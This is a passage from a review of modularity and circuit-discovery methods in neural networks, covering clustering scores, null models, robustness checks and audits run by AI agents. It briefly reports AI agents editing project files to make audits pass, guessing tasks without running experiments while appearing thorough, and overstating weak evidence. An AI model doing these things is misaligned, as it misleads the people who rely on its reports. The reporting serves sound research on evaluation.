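Clustering can find a group of neurons that nobody was looking for, unlike the circuit methods that the planted-circuit benchmarks test. But it is hard to show that an unstructured network wouldn't have produced an equally good group, and that the neurons in the group perform a function together.

### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. This ignores signs, so excitatory and inhibitory connections of equal strength look the same.

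An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the nodes into k clusters. It uses the edge strengths to give each node a position, with strongly connected nodes close together, and groups nodes that are near one another. The aim is a low normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of edges leaving cluster i) / (total degree of cluster i)

A node's degree is the combined strength of its edges, and a cluster's total degree is the sum over its nodes. The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of connection strength that runs between clusters.

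The other common score is modularity, Q:

Q = Σ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, eᵢ is the number inside cluster i, and dᵢ is the cluster's total degree. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the cluster if someone rewired the graph at random but kept each node's degree unchanged.

Take six nodes, with 1, 2 and 3 joined in a triangle, 4, 5 and 6 joined in another, and one edge between 3 and 4. There are seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them and has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Q is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or 0.36. Other divisions score worse:

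| Clusters | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} | 1.67 | 0.08 |

### Comparing trained networks with shuffled ones

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the clearest comparison with a null model. The researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They pruned each network, removing 90% of its weights, and divided it into four clusters. They then did the same with 320 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer.

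| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Strength crossing clusters, trained | Strength crossing clusters, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

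Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were *less* clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Even in the best case, 43% of the connection strength crossed from one cluster to another, and the researchers described the networks as "rather monolithic". A network can be more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles and still be far from a set of separate parts.

What a win proves depends on what the null model holds fixed:

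| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | The architecture | Training or pruning made the network more clusterable |
| Shuffle all weights in a layer | Also each layer's set of weights, including the zeros | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just how many are large or zero |
| Shuffle only the non-zero weights | Also which neurons have a connection | The strengths add to the clustering that the pattern of connections produces |

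The trained networks beat the third null model too. But the random rewiring used to define Q preserves each neuron's total connection strength, and none of the three null models does. Some of the trained networks' advantage could therefore come from a few neurons having much stronger connections than the rest.

A further control used images of random noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were generally no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the researchers cut the data to 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Noise has no meaningful sub-tasks for the clusters to match, so high clusterability shows that learning organised the weights, but not that the clusters are meaningful.

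Filan and colleagues later found that well-known networks trained on ImageNet reliably had lower n-cuts than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Inception-V3 also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it from separate branches. Medium-sized networks for CIFAR-10 usually didn't meet the 99-of-100 threshold unless training included both dropout and pruning.

The analysts' choices also mattered here. The main results used 12 clusters, and checks with 4, 7 and 10 agreed, but with two clusters none of the digit or clothing networks was significantly clusterable. Filan and colleagues also retrained some networks whose n-cut was close to zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. This was sensible, since the score reflected little about the bulk of the network, but it means they accepted a very good score only if the clusters looked reasonable.

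### Three problems with maximising Q

Many other studies look for the division with the highest Q. Network scientists worked out the weaknesses of this approach years before anyone applied it to modern neural networks.

Random graphs can have high modularity (Q) even though they have no planned structure. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) considers 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. A random division into seven equal groups puts about eight links inside each group, but there are so many possible divisions that one can typically find a division with about 36 in each. By the paper's formula, that division has a Q of about 0.49, and values above 0.3 or 0.4 usually count as a clear sign of modules.

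Putting every node in one cluster always gives a Q of 0, so any division with a positive Q scores higher. An algorithm that maximises Q will therefore hardly ever report that a network has no modules.

Maximizing Q can also miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy show this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. This happens because random rewiring of a large network would put less than one link, on average, between two such small groups, so even one link is more than expected by chance. With 20 groups in the ring instead of 30, keeping the groups separate gives the higher Q. Whether two groups count as one module can therefore depend on the size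 of the rest of the network.

Finally, very different divisions can score almost equally well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) calculates that in a network of 20 similar, loosely connected modules, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to combine such modules. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions differed even in which nodes belonged to the largest modules. Good and colleagues expect other clustering methods to have the same problem. The problem gets worse as a network becomes more modular, because there are more modules to combine.

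### Grouping by inputs or by effects

Analysts can also link neurons by what they do instead of by the weights between them. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight ways of measuring how similar two neurons are. Four are upstream measures, based on how the neurons respond to inputs, for example whether they are active on the same images. The other four are downstream measures, based on how the neurons affect the network's output or error.

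Upstream and downstream measures can easily conflict. Suppose two neurons both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for "9" and the other raises the score for "8". An upstream measure would group them together, while a downstream measure might separate them.

Lange and colleagues analysed 249 small networks that had learned to recognise digits, and chose the clusters in each layer by maximising Q. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks learned. An analyst who reports a network's modules has to say which kind of similarity they are based on.

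Dropout raised Q far more than the other kinds of regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because duplicates let the network keep working when training switched some neurons off. This duplication may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in the shuffling experiments. A group of duplicates gives a high score without being a module in the usual sense, which is a part with its own sub-task.

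Maximising Q sets the number of clusters, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. In these networks, it rarely gave more than six clusters for a layer of 64 neurons. But maximising Q can merge small modules. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found that a version of Q couldn't detect two simple cases, where all the neurons in a layer form one module or where each neuron is its own module. They added a separate test for these cases, to check whether two neurons share fewer connections to later layers than expected by chance.

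### Do the clusters do separate jobs?

The most direct test is to ablate a cluster and see what the network can no longer do. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers of several sizes in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They ablated the part of each cluster in a given layer and compared the effect with that of ablating 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

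Unusually many clusters did more damage when removed than the random groups did, but the typical cluster often didn't. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing a cluster did less damage on average than removing a random group. Clustering therefore found some important groups along with many unimportant ones. The random groups didn't match the clusters in connection strength, so some clusters may have mattered more simply because their neurons had stronger connections.

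If a cluster specialised in recognising cats, ablating it should reduce accuracy on cats much more than on other classes. Hod and colleagues found almost no sign of this, and ablating a cluster often reduced accuracy more evenly across classes than ablating a random group did. They got a more positive result when they generated images designed to activate a whole group of neurons at once, which usually worked better for clusters than for random groups. The neurons in a cluster thus tend to respond to related visual features, though the test doesn't show what they do with them. Hod and colleagues recommend clustering as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and these results don't support much more than that.

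Strong connections within a group of neurons don't guarantee that the group has a separate function, even in a network built from separate parts. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network can have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. The parts specialised reliably only when the connections between them were very sparse.

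### A network that learns addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identify modules by their function instead. They object to clustering neurons because a neuron can act like a wire shared by several computations, while the weights that do the computing are separate. They train a mask on individual weights for a chosen task and treat the weights it keeps as the module for that task.

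In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. A network made of reusable parts could send both pairs through the same adder. These are the results for a simple feedforward network:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
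| Those the mask keeps for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |

The network had mostly learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. Mask training's ability to assemble a circuit that the full network never uses can't explain the last row, because nobody trained the remaining weights to do c + d without the others. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to learn to send different inputs to the same adder, since the same weights have to both move and transform the data.

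When the network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, the operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Weight sharing seemed to depend more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. Modules may therefore not each match one function. A cluster may group neurons that serve the same inputs, and a network may contain several modules that do the same job.

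Image classifiers specialised as well. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed only for aeroplanes, accuracy on aeroplanes dropped sharply while the other classes were barely affected. The network began to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. A difference in methods may explain why this result seems opposite to that of Hod and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask to separate one class from the rest, and it could select individual weights. Hod and colleagues' clustering kept or removed whole neurons and used no information about classes.

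### Modules in language models

One recent approach for language models looks for small groups of neurons without assigning every neuron to a cluster. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of these groups in Llama-3.1-8B, for tasks ranging from grammatical agreement to copying and arithmetic. A group passes the paper's tests if it is both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed on 10.3% of new prompts.

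That is good evidence that small modules exist for some behaviours, and because the prompts were new, the groups can't have been fitted to them. But for nearly 90% of prompts, no small group passes. The model may handle those with larger groups, or with parts that don't correspond to neurons.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues for the second possibility. In most transformers, single neurons respond to mixtures of features, so sorting neurons into groups can hide modules that a different decomposition would reveal. The proposed test is again ablation, but it measures damage to other functions as well as to the intended one, because a group that is essential to everything would look important for any task tested.

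### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary networks are fairly monolithic, developers can try to train more modular ones. Filan and colleagues did this by changing only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, weakened connections between neurons with different tags, strengthened those between neurons with the same tag, then trained as usual. Simple networks that classified digits and clothing became more clusterable without losing accuracy, though the method worked much less well on convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, the extra clustering came from how the researchers set the starting weights, not from the task.

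They also tried adding a training penalty that indirectly encourages a low n-cut. It acts on eigenvalues calculated from the graph, which are small when the network is easy to divide. With pruning, seven of ten networks beat all 50 of their shuffles, compared with four of ten without the penalty, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled copies averaged even lower, at 8.14. The penalty had changed the weights so that even a random arrangement of them looked clusterable, which an analyst would miss without the shuffles.

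In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move an agent around a grid. They gave each neuron a position, penalised weights between distant neurons more heavily, and periodically swapped neurons to shorten the strong connections. As they increased the penalty, separate modules emerged for horizontal and vertical movement, and a third emerged in a three-dimensional version.

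The penalty contains no information about directions of movement, so that division must reflect the task. The task also limited how far the modules could separate. When the agent had to go to one of two keys, both modules kept using information about which key was correct, however strong the penalty. But the penalty also changed the networks' behaviour. In the games with moving obstacles, heavily penalised networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, and they succeeded somewhat less often.

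Finding these modules automatically required more choices. A standard algorithm for maximising Q split them up incorrectly, partly because each input neuron connects to so many others. Soligo and colleagues added a step that merges clusters whenever this improves a combined score for isolation and agreement with the neurons' activity. They report that isolation rose by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%, but the added step maximises both quantities, so the gains are weak evidence that the new clusters are right. They also changed the weights and watched how the agent moved, which is a better check.

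The direction modules are real parts of the network trained with the penalty, and someone who plans to use that network can rely on them if they pass the ablation tests. They are not evidence that a network trained without the penalty has the same parts, because the penalty may have created them.

Patil and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they knew the structure of their tasks. In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two others only on the remaining inputs. Ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers learned it perfectly, but their weights showed no clear separation between the two halves. The separation appeared after repeated pruning and retraining. In another task, several outputs reused the same intermediate result, and the researchers had to remove surplus neurons before connections. Pruning recovered the task structure, but each round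 of retraining also changed the network, so the modules at the end may not have existed at the start.

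## What can analysts do to keep their own choices out of the result?

Analysts have to choose prompts, a method and a threshold to decompose a network. But they can test which results hold under other choices, and they can make it harder for their expectations to influence their choices.

### Counting how often each edge survives

Swapnil Parekh's *CIRCUS* deals with pruning thresholds. It starts from an attribution graph, which describes how a model reaches one answer to one prompt. Most nodes are transcoder latents, and each edge has a weight for the direct effect of one node on another. Analysts usually prune this graph with one threshold for nodes and one for edges. CIRCUS prunes it under several pairs of thresholds and gives each edge e a stability score:

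s(e) = number of settings that keep e / number of settings

An edge with a score of 1 is core, an edge with at least 0.5 is contingent, and anything lower is noise. Here is an invented graph with five edges and four settings:

| Edge | Weight | Kept by settings | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Core |
| B | 25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Core |
| C | 20 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | Contingent |
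| D | 10 | 1, 4 | 0.5 | Contingent |
| E | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | Noise |

The core covers 65% of the total weight. Accepting edges with a score of at least 0.75 raises coverage to 85%, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises it to 95%, but the circuit then depends more on the settings.

The core, meaning the edges that survive every setting, is a new result only if each setting keeps some edge that another drops. If each setting is stricter than the last, the core is the same as the strictest setting's circuit. When Parekh tried three settings like this on Gemma-2-2B, the core matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts. When Parekh used nine settings, pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, the core matched a single setting's circuit on only eight prompts.

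Using more settings gives a smaller core. Three settings left 625 edges with 78% of the graph's influence, while 25 settings left roughly 180 to 265 edges with 72% to 74%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Parekh defines influence as the sum of the edge weights, but the contingent edges in the three-setting analysis supposedly carry another 45%, which would bring the total to 123%.

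Parekh got clearer results from patching the core's nodes, which means replacing their activations with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of other nodes with similar influence. The best single setting for each prompt still beat the core in 44 of 50 cases, although an analyst wouldn't know in advance which setting that was.

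Requiring unanimity can also discard real structure when edges can replace one another, as with the universal core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their largest model, so contingent edges are worth publishing alongside the core.

### A guarantee for edits to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep the settings fixed and vary the examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
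2. Run an ordinary discovery method on the rest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component (a neuron or an edge) is in the circuit.
4. Include a component if its share of runs is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of runs without it is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

Their theorem covers every component that the procedure includes or excludes. With confidence of at least 1 − α, the decision stays the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example:

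r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For images they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. Replacing one image affects only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a component found in 96% of runs must still appear in at least 56% of them. Replacing two images affects 64% of runs and could reduce the share to 32%, so the guarantee covers only one replacement.

The proof by Anani and colleagues shows only that most runs will still include each component of the certified circuit after the edit. This is weaker than their claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged". By the same arithmetic, a component included in 56% of runs would miss the 95% threshold, so someone who reran the procedure on the edited dataset might have to leave it out. They might also include a component on which the procedure first abstained.

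These are some of the results for the image classifier ResNet-101 (the first two rows) and GPT-2 small, with circuit size as a share of all components:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Size, ordinary | Size, certified | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% | 1 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% | 1 |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% | 9 |
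| Harder IOI, with added distractions | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% | 42 |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% | 50 |

The image results are less impressive than they look. Anani and colleagues tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The whole network classifies only 7% of the deceptive photographs correctly, while the circuit classifies 94% correctly, so the circuit is a poor description of what the network does with them.

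The smaller language circuits are better evidence, but large values of r leave few examples in each run. An r of 50 requires deleting 99% of the examples, and the dataset had 100 prompts, so a run would use one prompt on average and about 37% of runs would use none. No edge could then reach the 90% threshold used there unless the software redrew the empty samples or counted them in the edge's favour. Redrawing them would depart from the sampling that the theorem assumes.

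Deleting prompts also doesn't establish which prompts belong together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping prompts by their individual edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. This could separate prompts that a model handles with different mechanisms, even if the analyst thinks of them as one task. The groups are still hypotheses, though, and the analyst has to choose the clustering settings.

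### When every setting shares the same bias

A consensus can preserve any error that all the runs share, and more runs of the same kind only make that error look more certain. CIRCUS prunes a single attribution graph, so if the transcoders misrepresent the model, a false edge can get a perfect score. Certified Circuits never changes what the prompts have in common, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would look unimportant in all 1,000 runs on IOI. Neither method varies the metric, which was the most influential choice in Mahale's study.

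Analysts can vary more of their choices, but only the ones they think of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study in which Bertran and colleagues let AI agents analyse data with few instructions. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' analyses didn't fit the researchers' fixed list of options, and in one example a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

Analysts therefore need to check a consensus with a test that doesn't rely on the same assumptions. Running the whole procedure on random networks can reveal structure that the method itself creates. If the result depends on the choice of prompts, the circuit may fail on other kinds of prompts.

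### Fixing the plan and hiding the answer

Pre-registration makes it harder for analysts to choose settings based on the results they give. Mahale published the plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* in advance and drafted two abstracts before the main runs, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also kept a running log of every departure from the plan, noting whether the affected result had already been seen. When one group of confidence intervals turned out to be unusable, Mahale published the estimates without intervals instead of looking for a better formula.

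An arbitrary setting is still arbitrary if the analyst planned it. A result can also pass the planned test and still be misleading, as happened with Mahale's pooled comparison of statements and behaviour.

Blinding addresses analysts' expectations about labels. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), two people rated explanations from four AI models without knowing which model had written each one. The AI system also had to describe each part freely before it saw the five permitted role labels, so the list couldn't influence its first description. But the raters could check each explanation against a known answer, which they wouldn't have for an ordinary language model. Hiding the explainer's identity doesn't reveal whether a plausible explanation is false.

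### Collaborative auditing

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a permanent system of review. The call responds to the dispute between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues over networks that multiply permutations. Both teams' papers had passed peer review.

Lan and colleagues want a shared platform for failed replications, partial results and criticisms, which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Researchers would turn lessons from these into guidelines, such as running each method on a null model or checking an SAE latent for cases it misses through absorption. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and notify everyone following a claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

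They stress that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, because a checklist can discourage new methods or give a false sense of rigour. A checklist probably wouldn't have resolved the dispute that prompted the proposal, because that took a new theory. A shared platform might have revealed the conflict sooner. No one has adopted the proposal yet.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) carried out a narrower kind of audit in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an AI agent that reruns a project's code and gave it 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. They withheld the original report from the replicating agent so that the published answer wouldn't influence the replication.

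In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong one. In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 but omitted that it came from only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. The second error didn't affect the conclusion, but readers can't detect this kind of hidden choice from the report.

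The auditing agent caught 67 of the 87 failures human reviewers found, and 51 they had missed. Its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report. The count of 51 may be somewhat inflated, because a project failed an item if any of the agent's three runs failed it. Each project had only one reviewer, who was an author of the paper. In early trials, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

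### AI agents as analysts

AI agents could make independent re-analysis much less work, but an agent that has read the published answer isn't independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could inspect attention and run patching experiments. Its labels often matched the published ones, though not consistently, and a single pass over a fixed set of results did about as well. Since the agent was given the circuits, the study doesn't show whether it would have found the same circuits itself.

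Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory, without any experiments, but it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude did use the evidence. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from memory or from an ability to still see the pattern.

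Some disagreements arose because the published labels were inaccurate. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groups of heads from −1 to 1 by whether members were more interchangeable with each other than with outsiders. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, which is better than chance but far from clean separation. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

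Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using 84 InterpBench circuits with known answers and leaving out IOI. The best agent gave 79% of the 163 components the right role, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Full descriptions were harder, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, named the overall task as well as Khan and colleagues' system did, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Someone who saw only its answers would think it had analyzed the networks carefully. Newer models probably make fewer errors than those in these studies, but their training data is also more likely to include published circuits.

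Averaging the results of many AI agents doesn't guarantee neutrality. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses on the same financial data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), by contrast, a prompt expressing an anti-immigration view changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. None of these studies involved circuits, but they suggest that analysts who use agents for re-analysis should vary the model and publish the prompts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) partly follows this approach, using four models from two developers.

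### Predicting the result before the test

Analysts can also predict what an edit or a new input will do before they try it. Predictions are most useful where rival explanations disagree. For example, changing neuron D would show which reading of the XOR circuit is right. Prompts with two names of the same gender showed that many of Drori's pronoun circuits were wrong. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" was also a strong test of their components.

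Khan and colleagues require their system to write down what result would support or refute a hypothesis before it runs the experiment. The experiment also needs working code. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's plans the highest marks, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Bai and colleagues' auditing agent tested findings on new models as well as new data. Tests on new models are harder to interpret. The agent sometimes checked only that early layers played a similar role in the new model, which the human reviewers considered too weak. A circuit can also correctly describe one network even if another network does the task differently, so new inputs to the same network are a fairer test of the decomposition.

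A successful prediction may still fit several explanations, as Wu and colleagues found when they repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the coset account.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCUS | 5.5% more than one attribution run | Errors in the attribution graph |
| Certified Circuits | About 2.4 times one discovery run | Biases shared by the whole dataset |
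| Mahale's grid | 1,320 discovery runs | Options that nobody listed |
| Audit by an AI agent | Half an hour to an hour per project | 20 of the 87 failures that people found |
| Audit by a person | 2.2 hours per project on average | Failures that only show up when the code runs, if time is short |

The checks that take the least effort cover the fewest choices. Certified Circuits is fast because it scores each image once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs, which take 2.4 seconds instead of about 17 minutes. That shortcut wouldn't work for ACDC, where each deletion depends on the earlier ones. Compact proofs give a much stronger guarantee but take far more human work. Pre-registration needs almost no computing, and its main drawback is that the analyst has to decide on the details early.

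### What a report should state

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and then list the assumptions behind it. For the IOI circuit, two of these assumptions would be that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate dormant routes. For each assumption, authors would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of what evidence would count against it.

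None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger sample of 30, but this adds little evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill the new sections with boilerplate, so reviewers would have to judge the content.

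A list of assumptions doesn't tell readers how much the result depends on the analyst. For that, a report of a decomposition should also state:

- what the parts are, at what level of detail, and whether the claim is about which parts matter, what they do, or both;
- every setting, including the ones the analyst tried and dropped, and which of them the analyst fixed before seeing results;
- how often each part reappears across seeds, samples of prompts and settings, with the average overlap, the overlap expected by chance and the sizes of the circuits (Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable);
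- what the same procedure finds in a null model;
- the best alternative decomposition that the analyst could find, and a test on which the two disagree;
- the predictions made before testing, including the ones that failed;
- which steps an AI model carried out, with its prompts, and whether it could have known a published answer;
- the code, data and scores for every edge or latent, so that someone else can apply a different threshold.
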